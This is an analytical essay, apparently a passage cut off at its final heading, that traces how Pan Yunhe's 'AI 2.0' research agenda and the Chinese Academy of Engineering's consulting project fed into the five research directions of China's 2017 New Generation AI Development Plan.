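# How the "AI 2.0" agenda of Zhejiang University's Pan Yunhe shaped China's 2017 national AI plan

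## What Pan Yunhe meant by AI 2.0

"AI 2.0" is a name for a new stage in the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese computer scientist Pan Yunhe believed that the internet, sensors, big data and new social demands had brought this stage about. He set out the idea in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, a five-page paper published at the end of December 2016 in *Engineering*, the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He recommended that China pursue five directions of research: big data intelligence, crowd intelligence, cross-media intelligence, hybrid-augmented intelligence and autonomous intelligent systems. On July 20, 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which contains all five. It is harder to settle how much of the credit belongs to Pan, his university or the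 Academy, partly because Pan belonged to both institutions, and partly because a group of academicians had already taken the proposal to the leadership in July 2016, months before the paper appeared.

Pan was born in Hangzhou in 1946. The University of Macau's *Speaker Profile* of him lists an architecture degree from Tongji University in Shanghai in 1970 and a master's from the computer science department of Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou, in 1981. He stayed at Zhejiang, headed the department and the university's AI institute, and was president of the university from 1995 to 2006. The Academy is a state body of elected senior engineers, called academicians, that advises the government. It elected Pan in 1997, and he was its executive vice-president from 2006 to 2014. His research was mostly in computer graphics and computer-aided design, and the Computer History Museum's profile, *Yunhe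 Pan*, lists cross-media intelligence among the concepts he introduced. He gave the Academy as his only affiliation on the 2016 paper, but a month later, on an editorial about the same subject, he listed Zhejiang University first and the Academy second.

### The argument of the 2016 paper

Pan was writing in a year of great excitement about AI. By a count he cites, Google, Microsoft, Apple and other technology companies had bought about 140 AI firms since 2011. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Pan attributes the new stage of AI mainly to changes outside the laboratory, rather than to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He argues that AI is driven both by research and by the information environment, with the social goals that come with it, and that the environment is always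 the stronger force.

His evidence is the field's history of disappointments. In 1973 James Lighthill reported in Britain that research on automata and on the central nervous system had value but had produced little, and that research on robots had no value and should stop. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began work on a "fifth-generation" computer with 1,000 processing units, which was supposed to draw inferences, listen and speak. By 1992 the project had cost $850 million without a breakthrough on the key technical problems. Cyc, begun in 1984, was an attempt to write down all of human common sense by hand so that a computer could reason from it. (Pan places Cyc at Stanford, but its founder, Douglas Lenat, had left Stanford to build it at a research consortium in Texas.) Search engines and the web overtook it in the 1990s. Pan concludes that machines have to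 gather knowledge from their surroundings automatically, because experts cannot supply enough of it by hand.

Pan concludes that all of these efforts failed because AI did not fit the information environment around it. This explanation fits Cyc well but the others less well, so the history illustrates his thesis more than it proves it. His only further comment on the Lighthill report is that AI was still in its infancy. He concludes from Japan's effort that software and innovation should lead while hardware supports them, which is advice on running a research programme and has little to do with the supply of information.

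Pan then lists four changes that, in his view, had pushed AI into a new stage by 2016:

1. The information environment had changed. Phones, wearable devices, connected vehicles and city-wide sensors had added a third part, "cyber", to a world that used to have two, the physical and the human. Traffic is an easy case (the example is not Pan's): roads are physical, drivers are human, and a navigation service now watches both and alters how both behave.
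2. Social demand had grown. Cities, hospitals, logistics firms, factories and carmakers wanted AI, so outside needs were replacing academic curiosity as the motive for research.
3. The goals of AI had moved away from using a computer to simulate human intelligence. The new goals were systems that combine people with machines, systems that organise machines and crowds over a network, and larger systems such as "intelligent cities", which bring people, physical infrastructure and computing together.
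4. The data had changed. There was far more of it, much of it came from sensors, and it mixed text, pictures and sound. Pan expected this to put pressure on the Turing test, which judges a machine by its handling of symbols.

The change of goals is the weak point of the list, because Pan counts it among the causes of AI 2.0 and also uses it to define AI 2.0. Many researchers in 2016 were still trying to get machines to match or beat people at particular tasks, and AlphaGo, his own best example, was built to do that. The item is easier to read as a recommendation that China combine people, machines and networks instead of trying to imitate a person. The five directions follow fairly directly from that recommendation.

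The paper accordingly defines AI 2.0 broadly, as a new generation of AI based on a new information environment and new development goals. Pan gave a more technical description in *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (January 2017), calling it "a more explainable, robust, open, and general AI". The main technical idea there is to combine data-driven machine learning with knowledge-guided methods. Data-driven learning works from the bottom up, finding patterns in examples without being told what they mean. Knowledge-guided methods, the only kind Cyc used, work from the top down, starting from rules and facts that people already hold. Deep learning is mostly bottom-up, and Pan complains that its models are hard to explain and do not generalise well to new situations.

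Pan's case for China in particular rests on demand. He cites more than 330 Chinese cities with "intelligent city" projects, a market of over 80 billion yuan, and sales of 56,000 industrial robots in 2014, up 54 percent. He wanted AI 2.0 to build on what the country already had, such as e-commerce, express delivery and online government services. He also wanted it to build on earlier Chinese research, including cross-media computing, intelligent libraries and innovative design, all close to his own work.

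### The five directions

Pan's five-page 2016 paper had little room for technical detail. Most of the detail appeared in *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*, a Zhejiang University journal with Pan as editor-in-chief, which devoted its whole January 2017 issue to AI 2.0. Pan introduced the issue's six review papers and five research papers. A seventh review, on hybrid-augmented intelligence, appeared in the February issue. Only one of the seven reviews had a lead author at Zhejiang University, Zhuang Yueting. In the 2016 paper, Pan thanks eight colleagues for their conversations, and at least six of them co-wrote one of these reviews. He also thanks Xu Kuangdi and Zhou Ji, successive presidents of the Academy, and writes that he would not have completed the work without them.

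Big data intelligence means turning large amounts of data into knowledge, and knowledge into decisions. Pan's main example is AlphaGo, which learned from records of human games and then from games against itself. It developed something like an intuition about the next move and could estimate the chance of winning from any position. Another DeepMind program controlled 120 variables in a Google data centre, including the refrigeration, fans and windows, and improved power efficiency by 15 percent. Pan also says it saved hundreds of billions of dollars, but that is far more than Google can have spent on electricity. He had in mind a similar use in China, where data centres, by his figures, consumed as much electricity as the Three Gorges hydroelectric station generated. He also proposes applying big data intelligence to medicine, the economy and city management.

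Zhuang Yueting and colleagues reviewed this direction for the special issue. By Pan's summary, they concluded that the way to explainable, robust and general AI is to combine machine learning with human knowledge, including "common priors", the assumptions people hold before they see any data. For example, a diagnostic program would learn from patient records but start with some of what doctors know about how diseases progress. It would then need fewer examples, and a doctor could follow more of its reasoning.

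Crowd intelligence is problem-solving by many people and machines linked through the internet. Pan divides it into three levels of complexity, taken from a 2016 article in *Science*. The simplest is crowdsourcing, in which an organiser splits a job into small tasks and hands them out. Next come complex workflows, and then "problem-solving ecosystems". His main example is EyeWire, an online game from Princeton University in which 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries coloured in nerve cells, helping to map how the mammalian retina detects motion. He also cites Wikipedia and the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu and Zhihu. Pan considers the theory preliminary and asks for research on how such crowds can stay orderly and safe while they learn and evolve. He names scientific research and economic development as uses, which are vaguer than those he gives for any of the other directions.

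Li, Wu and Wang (2017) wrote the corresponding review, *Crowd intelligence in AI 2.0 era*. Li Wei was at Beihang University in Beijing, and his co-authors came from the National University of Defense Technology, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhejiang University and Nanjing University. The review distinguishes crowd intelligence from the older ideas of crowdsourcing and human computation, and sorts existing platforms into four categories. In a research paper from the same issue, which Pan describes in his editorial, Liang and colleagues model how to assign tasks to workers who keep arriving at unpredictable times, so that a good plan may become a bad one within minutes. In another, Zhou and colleagues combine labels from a crowd with deep learning to decide which person or place a name in a text refers to, such as whether "Washington" means the man, the city or the state.

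Cross-media intelligence is the direction most closely tied to Pan himself. It means perceiving, learning and reasoning across text, images, sound and video together, as people do without noticing. Pan writes that "Chinese scientists" proposed cross-media computing, citing a 2008 paper he co-wrote with Zhuang Yueting and others. He also finds the term in a *Nature* article that he dates to 2013, though he lists it as 2010 in his references. His example of a working technique is software that describes videos in text. He also mentions the phone game Pokémon Go because it lays three-dimensional graphics over live video. The proposed uses are security, design and the digital creative industries.

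By 2016, computers could describe pictures and video because researchers had learned to join two kinds of neural network. A convolutional network scans an image through small windows, layer by layer, and reduces it to a compact set of features. A recurrent network then turns those features into a sentence one word at a time, keeping a memory of what it has already produced. The special issue had two reviews in this area, both with lead authors at Peking University. Peng Yuxin's covers how to represent different media in a common form, how to mine and reason over them, and how the resulting knowledge should change over time. Tian Yonghong's covers machine vision, hearing and speech. Pan's scheme has no separate direction for perception, so Tian's review fits best here, though autonomous machines need the same abilities.

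Hybrid-augmented intelligence covers systems in which humans and machines work together and do better than either alone, which Pan sums up as "1 + 1 > 2". He introduces it by predicting that machines may surpass human intelligence in specialised fields but are unlikely to do so in general intelligence within the next 60 years. He gives no argument for the figure, which happens to match the 60 years of AI history he has just reviewed. The forecast matters to his case because if machines were going to overtake people in general ability within a decade or two, the human half of a hybrid system might soon add little, and there would be less reason to build a national research direction around the partnership. His examples are wearable devices, exoskeletons, intelligent-driving vehicles and surgery that a human and a machine perform together. The uses he hopes for include aided education.

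*Hybrid-augmented intelligence* (Zheng, Liu and Ren, 2017), from Xi'an Jiaotong University, reviewed this direction. The journal received it on January 16, 2017 and accepted it six days later. The subtitle, "collaboration and cognition", refers to two ways of making a hybrid. One is to have the machine pass difficult or uncertain cases to a person and learn from the answers. The other is to build models of human cognition into the machine. Only the first is a partnership in Pan's sense, because the second is closer to the old goal of imitating the human mind, which he wanted AI to move beyond.

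Autonomous intelligent systems are machines that act without constant human control. In discussing them, Pan argues against humanlike and animal-like robots, most of which, he writes, had failed in use over 60 years. He cites the American military's four-legged "mechanical mule". After a trial, the army went back to developing unmanned combat vehicles. Driverless vehicles and drones had advanced much faster than robots. Pan infers that making existing machinery autonomous is cheaper and easier than building a mechanical body, and he thought this especially important for Chinese manufacturing. The uses he lists include unmanned vehicles, service equipment, intelligent factories, robotics and aided education. He had already put the last two under hybrid-augmented intelligence, so the two directions overlap.

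*Current trends in the development of intelligent unmanned autonomous systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2017), a review led by Zhang Tao of Tsinghua University, divides the technology into seven areas: the underlying AI, unmanned vehicles, drones, service robots, space robots, marine robots and unmanned factories. It distinguishes three levels of control for drones. Under remote control, a person flies the aircraft. Under automatic control, the aircraft holds its own height, speed and course, but only along a path programmed in advance. An autonomous drone would notice a risk of collision, change its route, and return to the original path once the danger had passed. Zhang and colleagues judged that most drones had reached only automatic control. American military drones scored below three on a ten-level scale that the US Department of Defense published in 2005. By 2017, some civilian drones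 were more autonomous than military ones, since they could avoid obstacles in real time and fly in formation.

Zhang and colleagues report that China already had a base in driverless cars. The National University of Defense Technology had developed an autonomous car that drove at 130 km/h on the highway, and the National Natural Science Foundation had run seven driverless-car competitions between 2008 and 2015. The United States led in road data. Google had tested its cars over 1.4 million miles, and Tesla had collected data from 780 million miles and was adding another million every ten hours. Zhang and colleagues list situational awareness, decision-making, high-speed control, precise maps, evaluation methods and reliability as open problems. They also discuss military uses at some length, including about 8,000 unmanned ground vehicles used in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, whereas Pan's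 proposed applications are all civilian.

Li Bohu, of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, led a separate review of intelligent manufacturing, which Pan describes as the integration of AI with communications, manufacturing and product technology. Intelligent manufacturing is an application rather than a sixth direction, but the review takes up the interest in industry that Pan had expressed in 2016.

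Pan ends the 2016 paper by suggesting that, because AI 2.0 will greatly affect human development, scientists and think tanks from different countries should work together to develop it appropriately. The suggestion is one sentence long, and he does not say which countries should take part or what they should work on.

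## From the academicians' proposal to the State Council, 2016–2017

When Pan's paper appeared at the end of December 2016, the Academy had been studying AI 2.0 for a year and the government was already drafting its plan. Two accounts cover most of what happened. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, described the drafting at a press briefing on July 21, 2017, the day after the plan's release, and the State Council Information Office (2017) published the transcript. Wu Fei, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, covered the earlier steps in his slides for a workshop on research grants, *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展* (2019; roughly, "Driving AI innovation by bringing disciplines together"). The accounts mostly agree, but they differ on one date and on whom they mention.

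### The Academy's consulting project

According to Wu, AI 2.0 goes back at least to July 2015, when Pan discussed it with Zhou Ji, then the Academy's president, and Zhou's predecessor, Xu Kuangdi. Xu was a former mayor of Shanghai, so he probably had better access to the country's leaders than most engineers. On December 21, 2015, the Academy approved a major consulting project, "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China", with Pan in charge. In such projects, the Academy brings together academicians and other specialists to study a question and advise the government.

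The project had seven groups: one for each of the five directions, one for applications, and one to combine the results. Pan led the last group and the one on big data intelligence. Wu lists the leaders and deputies of the other groups as follows.

| Group | Leader | Deputies at Zhejiang University | Deputies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big data intelligence | Pan Yunhe, Zhejiang University | Chen Chun, Tan Jianrong | none |
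| Crowd intelligence | Li Wei, Beihang University | none | Li Guojie |
| Cross-media intelligence | Gao Wen, Peking University | none | He Xingui |
| Hybrid-augmented intelligence | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University | none | Xu Yangsheng |
| Autonomous intelligent systems | Wu Cheng, Tsinghua University | Sun Youxian | Wang Tianran |
| Applications | Li Bohu, China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation | Li Lanjuan | Xu Zhilei, Sun Jiulin, Wu Zhiqiang |

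The reviews in the January and February 2017 issues of the Zhejiang journal follow this structure closely. Each group's matching review had a lead author from the group leader's institution, and three leaders (Li Wei, Zheng Nanning and Li Bohu) wrote their groups' reviews themselves. The reviews therefore look like the project's public output rather than independent responses to Pan's ideas.

The project held its launch meeting in Beijing on March 22, 2016. Pan presented the overall study, and the six other groups presented their research plans. Wu reports that unnamed leaders had advised that AI research should "lay eggs along the way" by producing useful applications before the long-term work was finished. At the meeting, the project's members took this advice and decided to send the government a proposal for a national programme. The government acted on this early recommendation without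 waiting for the full study, which passed its final review in April 2018, nine months after the plan came out.

### From the proposal to the plan

According to Wu, the project submitted its proposal in mid-May 2016, recommending in the title that China launch a major science and technology programme called "China AI 2.0". On July 17, the project's members met in Shanghai to hear and study the central leadership's written comments. Chinese leaders often respond to a document by writing comments on it (*pishi*), which officials treat as instructions.

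At the State Council Information Office briefing, Li Meng dated the proposal to July 2016. He attributed it to "Xu Kuangdi and other academicians" and gave a nearly identical title without the "2.0". He and Wu are almost certainly describing the same document. July was probably when the leadership replied. Wu's earlier date is the better date for the submission, because his chronology is more detailed and he was close to the work (Pan's 2016 paper thanks him for supplying data).

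The text of the proposal does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot check how much of it made it into the plan. Wu's slide about the leadership's reply quotes the statement that the rapid development of AI technology will profoundly change human social life and the world. Li Meng attributed almost the same words to Xi Jinping. With the word "technology" removed, they became the opening sentence of the plan, the State Council's *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017). Xi may have taken the idea from the proposal or supplied it himself.

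Li Meng said that the leadership quickly accepted the proposal and decided to draw up a plan and set up a major research project. The science ministry then commissioned the Academy to work out a strategy. On September 1, 2016, the Academy held a meeting to found an expert committee and discuss the planning. *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a Fudan University news item about a professor who attended, gives the purpose as a medium- and long-term strategy to support China's leadership in AI by 2030. It also reports that the experts meant to work from big data AI, group intelligence, perception and cross-media reasoning, hybrid intelligence, autonomous unmanned systems and new applications. These are the Academy's six groups under slightly different names. The 2030 horizon and the five directions were thus in place by the time the expert committee first met.

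The science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning agency) and the Academy led the drafting. Li Meng said they worked under the direct leadership of Vice-Premier Liu Yandong. He said several hundred experts took part in the research and drafting, including members of both the Academy and the separate Chinese Academy of Sciences, researchers from leading universities, and AI specialists from companies. He also said the Academy's earlier research had given the drafters a good foundation.

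The draft then went up for approval. Wu lists three stages: a leading group on reform of the science and technology system, an executive meeting of the State Council, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. Li Meng mentioned only the Standing Committee and the State Council, in that order, though he may have been listing them by rank. The plan is dated July 8, 2017, and the State Council released it on July 20, about fourteen months after the academicians sent in their proposal.

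### What the dates say about Pan's paper

Pan's 2016 paper came out seven months after the academicians submitted their proposal and almost four months after the expert committee's first meeting. It is therefore unsafe to assume that everything the 2017 plan shares with the paper was taken from it. The drafters could have read the paper, but they had no need to, because Pan and his colleagues were already advising them. Where the wording is the same, the same people may simply have written both texts.

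The five directions are older than the paper. Wu made his slides in 2019 and could have projected the later scheme back onto the launch meeting of March 2016. But his labels for that meeting, such as "autonomous advanced unmanned systems", are clumsier than the final ones, which suggests that he took them from the original agenda. Fudan University also published its list in September 2016, before anyone could have known what the plan would contain. The paper is therefore good evidence of what the project's leader thought while the government was drafting the plan, but it only weakly supports the claim that the drafters copied from him. Settling that would require the May proposal or the early drafts of the plan.

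### The university or the Academy?

Zhejiang University's claim rests mainly on Pan. The publisher of his 2026 book, *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, describes him as the "proposer and leader" of the Academy's project. It also says he played "a pivotal role" in drafting the plan and advocated a place for AI among the state's major research programmes. A publisher has an incentive to praise its author, but Wu's chronology supports the claim about the project. I would put less weight on the claim about the drafting, which no independent account confirms in any detail.

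The record of who wrote which part of the plan is thin: neither Li Meng nor Wu says.

Pan also brought in colleagues. Five of the 17 leaders and deputies on Wu's list were at Zhejiang, more than at any other university. According to Pan's editorial, Zhuang Yueting wrote the review of big data intelligence with Wu and Chen Chun, the senior deputy for that direction. But people at other universities led four of the five directions, and they had their own research programmes.

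The Academy's claim rests on its institutional role. It approved the study, recruited experts from rival universities and state companies, and helped draft the plan. Its senior members also had the standing to put a proposal before the leadership. Neither account describes a comparable formal role for the university. At the State Council Information Office briefing, Li Meng named the Academy and Xu Kuangdi but not Zhejiang University or Pan. His omission of Pan means little, though, because he named none of the other academicians either, and Xu was the obvious choice because of his seniority.

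Pan's affiliations do not help much, because he signed the 2016 paper from the Academy alone, while Wu lists him under Zhejiang in the project's roster. In *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, published in the journal he edited, Pan (2018) presents the plan simply as a guideline that the Chinese government had issued and does not claim it as his own.

*Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in June 2020, gives a more collective account. Pan, Wu and Zhuang were among its authors, who describe themselves as experts from academia and industry "involved in various stages of the plan". According to USTC's *A Panorama of AI in China*, a group within the AI Young Scientists Union of China organised the paper and collected views from a wide range of universities and companies. This is more consistent with Li Meng's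 description of several hundred contributors than with an account centred on one university.

On this evidence, Pan has the strongest claim of any individual to credit for AI 2.0, and the Academy has the strongest claim of any institution to credit for getting it into a national plan. Zhejiang University supplied the project's leader and more of its members than any other university. That was a substantial contribution, but it did not amount to writing the plan.

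### Other pressures for a national plan

The Academy approved the project eleven weeks before the first game of AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo's victory did not prompt it. The victory may well have affected what happened next. A week after the last game, the members decided at the launch meeting to write to the government. Wu does not connect the two events, but it must have been easier to win support for a proposed national AI programme that spring than a year earlier.

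Others were already asking for something similar. Shortly after the match, Deng Zhidong, a professor at Tsinghua University, published *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016) ("Suggestions on developing China's AI technology and industry"). He reports that the heads of the search company Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek had used that year's meetings of China's legislature and its main political advisory body to urge the government to make AI a national strategy.

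Deng built his programme around deep learning, particularly convolutional networks, citing their rapid progress at recognising objects. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of object, the share of pictures for which a network's five best guesses were all wrong had fallen from 15.3 percent in 2012 to 3.08 percent in February 2016, compared with 5.1 percent for humans. He wanted China to turn such networks into products and to extend them from perception to reasoning and planning. He also asked for public centres to collect and manage data, graphics-processor servers, specialised chips, and Chinese counterparts to Los Alamos National Laboratory and DARPA, the American military's research agency.

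Deng and Pan both wanted central direction, but they would have organised the work differently. Deng started from a technique that was succeeding and asked what it needed, while Pan started from changes in society and the information environment and arrived at five broad kinds of system. Deng's article suggests that China might well have produced a national AI plan without Pan, though it is much less likely that the plan would have had these five directions.

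The government had also begun to act on AI before the academicians wrote to it. Deng points out that its 2015 "Internet Plus" guidance, a policy for spreading internet technology through the economy, had called for faster breakthroughs in core AI technologies. In May 2016, the same month as the proposal, four government bodies issued a three-year "Internet Plus" action plan for AI, aimed mainly at building industry and products. Two of the four, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, later helped draft the 2017 plan. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025) also lists a July 2016 science and technology plan that names AI. Li Meng called the 2017 plan China's first systematic deployment in the field, which is fair if "systematic" is meant to distinguish it from these earlier policies.

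The influence of American policy is harder to judge. In October 2016, the White House published a national strategic plan for AI research, which included human-AI collaboration among its priorities. Fudan University had already reported the five directions in September, so the American plan could not have suggested them, but it could have influenced the rest of the drafting. Li Meng said at the State Council Information Office briefing that the drafters had studied foreign AI plans and the experience of large foreign companies, but he did not name a country. The main lesson he drew was how much those companies valued talent. Asked whether China meant to challenge American dominance, he replied that the plan was not aimed at any country. The State Council, however, describes AI as a new focus of international competition and says that the main developed countries treat it as a major strategy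 for competitiveness and national security.

Finally, the ministries had interests of their own. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argue that a science ministry with waning influence drove the plan. They point out that it ties AI to almost every other notable science programme and places a new office for promoting the plan inside the ministry. Rogier Creemers adds in the same paper that some passages are meant to placate parts of a bureaucracy that works by consensus. These are inferences from the finished text, made within two weeks of its release. They are compatible with the Academy's role, because the ministry could have taken up the academicians' five directions and still wanted a much broader document, with something in it for each agency whose agreement it needed.

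## What the 2017 plan kept, changed and added

The 2017 plan contains much of Pan's AI 2.0 agenda but never uses the phrase "AI 2.0". The State Council writes instead about "new-generation" AI, which is close to Pan's own definition of AI 2.0 as a new generation of AI.

Any close comparison has to use the Chinese text. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) produced the standard English version, *Full Translation*, within two weeks of the plan's release. It is good enough for most purposes, but it translates one important Chinese term five different ways and mistranslates a few technical ones. For example, it translates "deep reinforcement learning", the trial-and-error method that helped AlphaGo win, as "deep intensive learning".

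### The new stage and the five directions

The State Council's explanation of why AI is changing is largely the same as Pan's. It writes that AI, after more than 60 years, has entered a new stage because of the mobile internet, big data, sensor networks and strong demand from the economy and society. It adds supercomputing and brain science to Pan's causes and lists deep learning first among the new features of AI. It does not repeat Pan's claim that the information environment always matters more than research.

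All five directions appear in the plan, though not in every part of it and sometimes under different names. The numbers in the table show each item's position in the plan's lists.

| Direction | Opening | 2020 target | 2030 target | Basic theories | Key technologies | Support platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big data intelligence | Big-data-driven knowledge learning | Big data intelligence | Absent | 1. Big data intelligence | 1. Knowledge computing engines and knowledge services | None of its own; some big data platforms under 1, open-source software and hardware |
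| Crowd intelligence | Crowd-integrated intelligence | Crowd intelligence | Crowd intelligence | 4. Crowd intelligence | 3. Key crowd intelligence technologies | 2. Crowd intelligence services |
| Cross-media intelligence | Cross-media collaborative processing | Cross-media intelligence | Absent | 2. Cross-media sensing and computing | 2. Cross-media analysis and reasoning | None |
| Hybrid-augmented intelligence | Human–machine collaborative augmented intelligence | Hybrid-augmented intelligence | Hybrid intelligence | 3. Hybrid-augmented intelligence | 4. New architectures and technologies for hybrid-augmented intelligence | 3. Hybrid-augmented intelligence |
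| Autonomous intelligent systems | Autonomous intelligent systems | Autonomous intelligent systems | Autonomous intelligence | 5. Autonomous coordination and control, and optimised decision-making | 5. Intelligent technologies for autonomous unmanned systems | 4. Autonomous unmanned systems |

Pan's five directions are the first five of the plan's eight basic theories. The State Council describes these five as having clear applications and a good chance of upgrading AI technology. It describes the other three (advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing) as work that might change the whole paradigm of AI. Pan had a larger role in mind for his five directions, which he thought together made up a new stage of the field.

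In return, the five directions got the central place in the major project, the state research programme that the plan sets up. The State Council calls this "1+N", meaning one new project surrounded by existing programmes that also touch on AI. Of the plan's theories and technologies, its description of the "1" names only the five theories and the five matching technologies. The list is open-ended, so it does not exclude the others. But Qin Yong, who headed the science ministry's high-tech department, also said at the July 21 briefing that the project would follow the five directions, from basic theory to applications, according to the State Council Information Office.

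### The briefing's definition of new-generation AI

At the same briefing, a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV asked what "new generation" meant. Li Meng, the vice-minister, answered with five contrasts between the old AI and the new. Pan had listed five very similar shifts in his 2016 paper, in the same order.

| Subject | Pan's shifts, December 2016 | Li Meng's contrasts, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
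| Knowledge | Towards learning that combines data with knowledge guidance and is explainable and more general | From knowledge that people encode to knowledge that machines learn from big data |
| Media | From handling visual, auditory and written data by category to cross-media cognition, learning and inference | From handling multimedia data by type to cross-media cognition, learning and reasoning |
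| People and machines | From pursuing an intelligent machine to high-level human–machine collaboration and fusion | The same, with brain–machine collaboration added |
| Crowds | From individual intelligence to a higher, internet-based community intelligence | From individual intelligence to crowd intelligence based on the internet and big data |
| Robots | From robotics to a wider range of autonomous intelligent systems | From humanlike robots to a wider range of autonomous intelligent systems |

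Only the first row differs much. Li Meng said that new-generation AI was mainly AI based on big data, and he left out the human knowledge that Pan wanted to combine with the data. He was probably simplifying for journalists, because the first item in the plan's list of theories is research on combining data-driven and knowledge-guided methods.

The resemblance continues in the rest of Li Meng's answer. Pan had written that AI 2.0 would enhance human intellectual activity, enter daily life through cross-media and autonomous systems, read, manage and recombine human knowledge, and make suggestions about production, resources and the environment. Li Meng made all of these points in the same order, with nearly the same examples, but left out Pan's suggestion that AI would become part of the human body. He is very unlikely to have arrived at this list independently. Either his staff used Pan's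 paper, or both men drew on an earlier text from the Academy's project. Li Meng himself said that Chinese and foreign experts broadly agreed on the division into generations.

Li Meng differed from Pan on human-level AI. According to the State Council Information Office transcript, he said experts generally expected "strong" AI, close to human intelligence, around 2050, and that it would need breakthroughs in brain science. Pan thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years, or before the mid-2070s. The two forecasts can both be true, because coming close to human intelligence is a lower bar than surpassing it. But the forecast Li Meng cited gives a government more reason to fund brain research. Unlike Pan, he also included brain-inspired mechanisms in his definition of new-generation AI.

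### Changes of order, name and emphasis

Pan recommended the directions in the order big data, crowd, cross-media, hybrid and autonomous. The plan's opening and its list of theories move crowd intelligence from second place to fourth. This is probably not a demotion, because Pan's own five shifts follow the same order. The 2020 target and the list of technologies use another order, with crowd intelligence third.

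Some of the new names change the content. The State Council divides cross-media intelligence into "sensing and computing" (seeing and hearing) and "analysis and reasoning" (connecting what a machine has seen, heard and read). It narrows the theory of autonomous systems to "coordination and control" and "optimised decision-making", meaning how unmanned machines sense and work together and how they choose what to do. This item also includes "three-way" coordination among people, machines and physical things, which probably echoes the three-part world in Pan's paper.

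The most surprising change is to hybrid-augmented intelligence, where the State Council wants systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed" the human level. Under Pan's formula of "1 + 1 > 2", a partnership that only approached the human level would be a failure, since the person would do better alone. The target makes more sense for a machine with a built-in model of human cognition, the second kind of hybrid that Zheng and colleagues describe. But they also wrote that no machine, however intelligent, could completely replace people, because so many human problems are uncertain and open-ended.

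The 2030 target includes only three of Pan's five directions. It drops big data intelligence and cross-media intelligence, and puts brain-inspired intelligence first. The two dropped directions are also the two without a platform named after them, and the two closest to Pan's own work. The omissions may mean little, because the 2030 list ends with "and other areas", and the State Council may have expected both directions to mature earlier, since it names them in the 2020 target. Big data also had a separate state research project, which appears among the "N".

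### Crowd intelligence through the plan

The Chinese term for crowd intelligence is 群体智能, and Li and colleagues use the two terms in the Chinese and English titles of their review. Creemers and colleagues usually translate it as "swarm intelligence", but use "mass" and "collective" in the passage on theory, "crowd" in parts of the list of technologies, and "group" for the platforms. "Swarm" is the most misleading of these, because in English it suggests insects or drones rather than people online. A reader of the translation could easily mistake crowd intelligence for a drone programme, and would have no way of knowing that the "group" platform belongs to the "swarm" theory.

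The Chinese text is clearer. The State Council wants an internet-based theory of crowd intelligence, and technology for tens of millions of participants across the country. The phrase "coordinated decision-making and control" for "mobile" crowd intelligence leaves some room for the other reading, because it could refer to moving machines as well as to people with phones.

The theory item covers how crowds organise themselves, how they learn, what motivates their members, and how groups develop abilities that no single member has. Motivation is the most concrete of these problems. For example, a navigation service that asks drivers to report blocked roads needs a reward rule that makes honest reports worth the effort, since careless ones take almost none. The State Council asks for "computable" incentive algorithms, meaning rules of this kind that software can apply to a very large crowd.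 Li and colleagues' review cites many papers on the same problem.

The technology item then covers finding and generating knowledge, sharing it, evaluating it and keeping the crowd's interactions safe. This is close to what Pan had asked for. The plan's platforms also fit the two uses he had named, science and economic development. They include one service for collaborative innovation in science and technology and another for the sharing economy. Two more platforms are for crowds to write and test software, a use Pan does not mention. They fit the interests of the Academy's group leader, Li Wei, whose laboratory specialised in software development.

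The State Council also claimed that China already had a basic ability to leap ahead in crowd intelligence. Pan had called the field's theory and technology preliminary only seven months earlier. Both claims can be true, because it is easier to get ahead in a field that nobody has developed very far.

### Where the technical lists came from

Pan's paper is too short to have supplied most of the technical detail in the plan. The reviews in the January and February 2017 issues of the Zhejiang journal are much closer. The best match is Peng, Zhu and Zhao (2017), in *Cross-media analysis and reasoning*, who organise their subject under seven headings:

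1. representing different media in a common form
2. understanding how they relate, and mining them for knowledge
3. building knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts
4. reasoning over knowledge as it changes
5. describing and generating media
6. intelligent engines
7. applications

The plan's item on cross-media technology lists the first six in the same order and in nearly the same Chinese words, but replaces applications with a verification system.

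The plan's theory of cross-media sensing also matches the special issue's review of machine perception. Both cover vision beyond human ability, hearing in natural surroundings, speech in natural conversation, machines that learn from what they perceive, and an engine for perception and reasoning across a whole city. The last item is so specific that the match is probably not a coincidence. The plan's list of autonomous technologies includes every kind of machine that Zhang and colleagues had reviewed, and adds ships, railways and polar robots.

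On big data intelligence, *Challenges and opportunities* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes turning big data into structured knowledge and enabling better decisions. The State Council's plan similarly calls for going "from big data to knowledge, and from knowledge to decisions". Pan's paper is slightly further from the plan's wording, because its second step leads to "intelligent behavior". Zhuang and colleagues also describe a move from task-specific intelligence towards artificial general intelligence, and the plan's list includes mathematical models of "general" AI. English readers may miss this parallel because the translation has "common AI data models".

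These matches link the plan more firmly to the Academy's project than to Pan's paper, but they do not show which text came first. Peng and colleagues submitted their review on December 7, 2016, three months after the expert committee first met, so their review could have followed a draft of the plan.

### What the plan added

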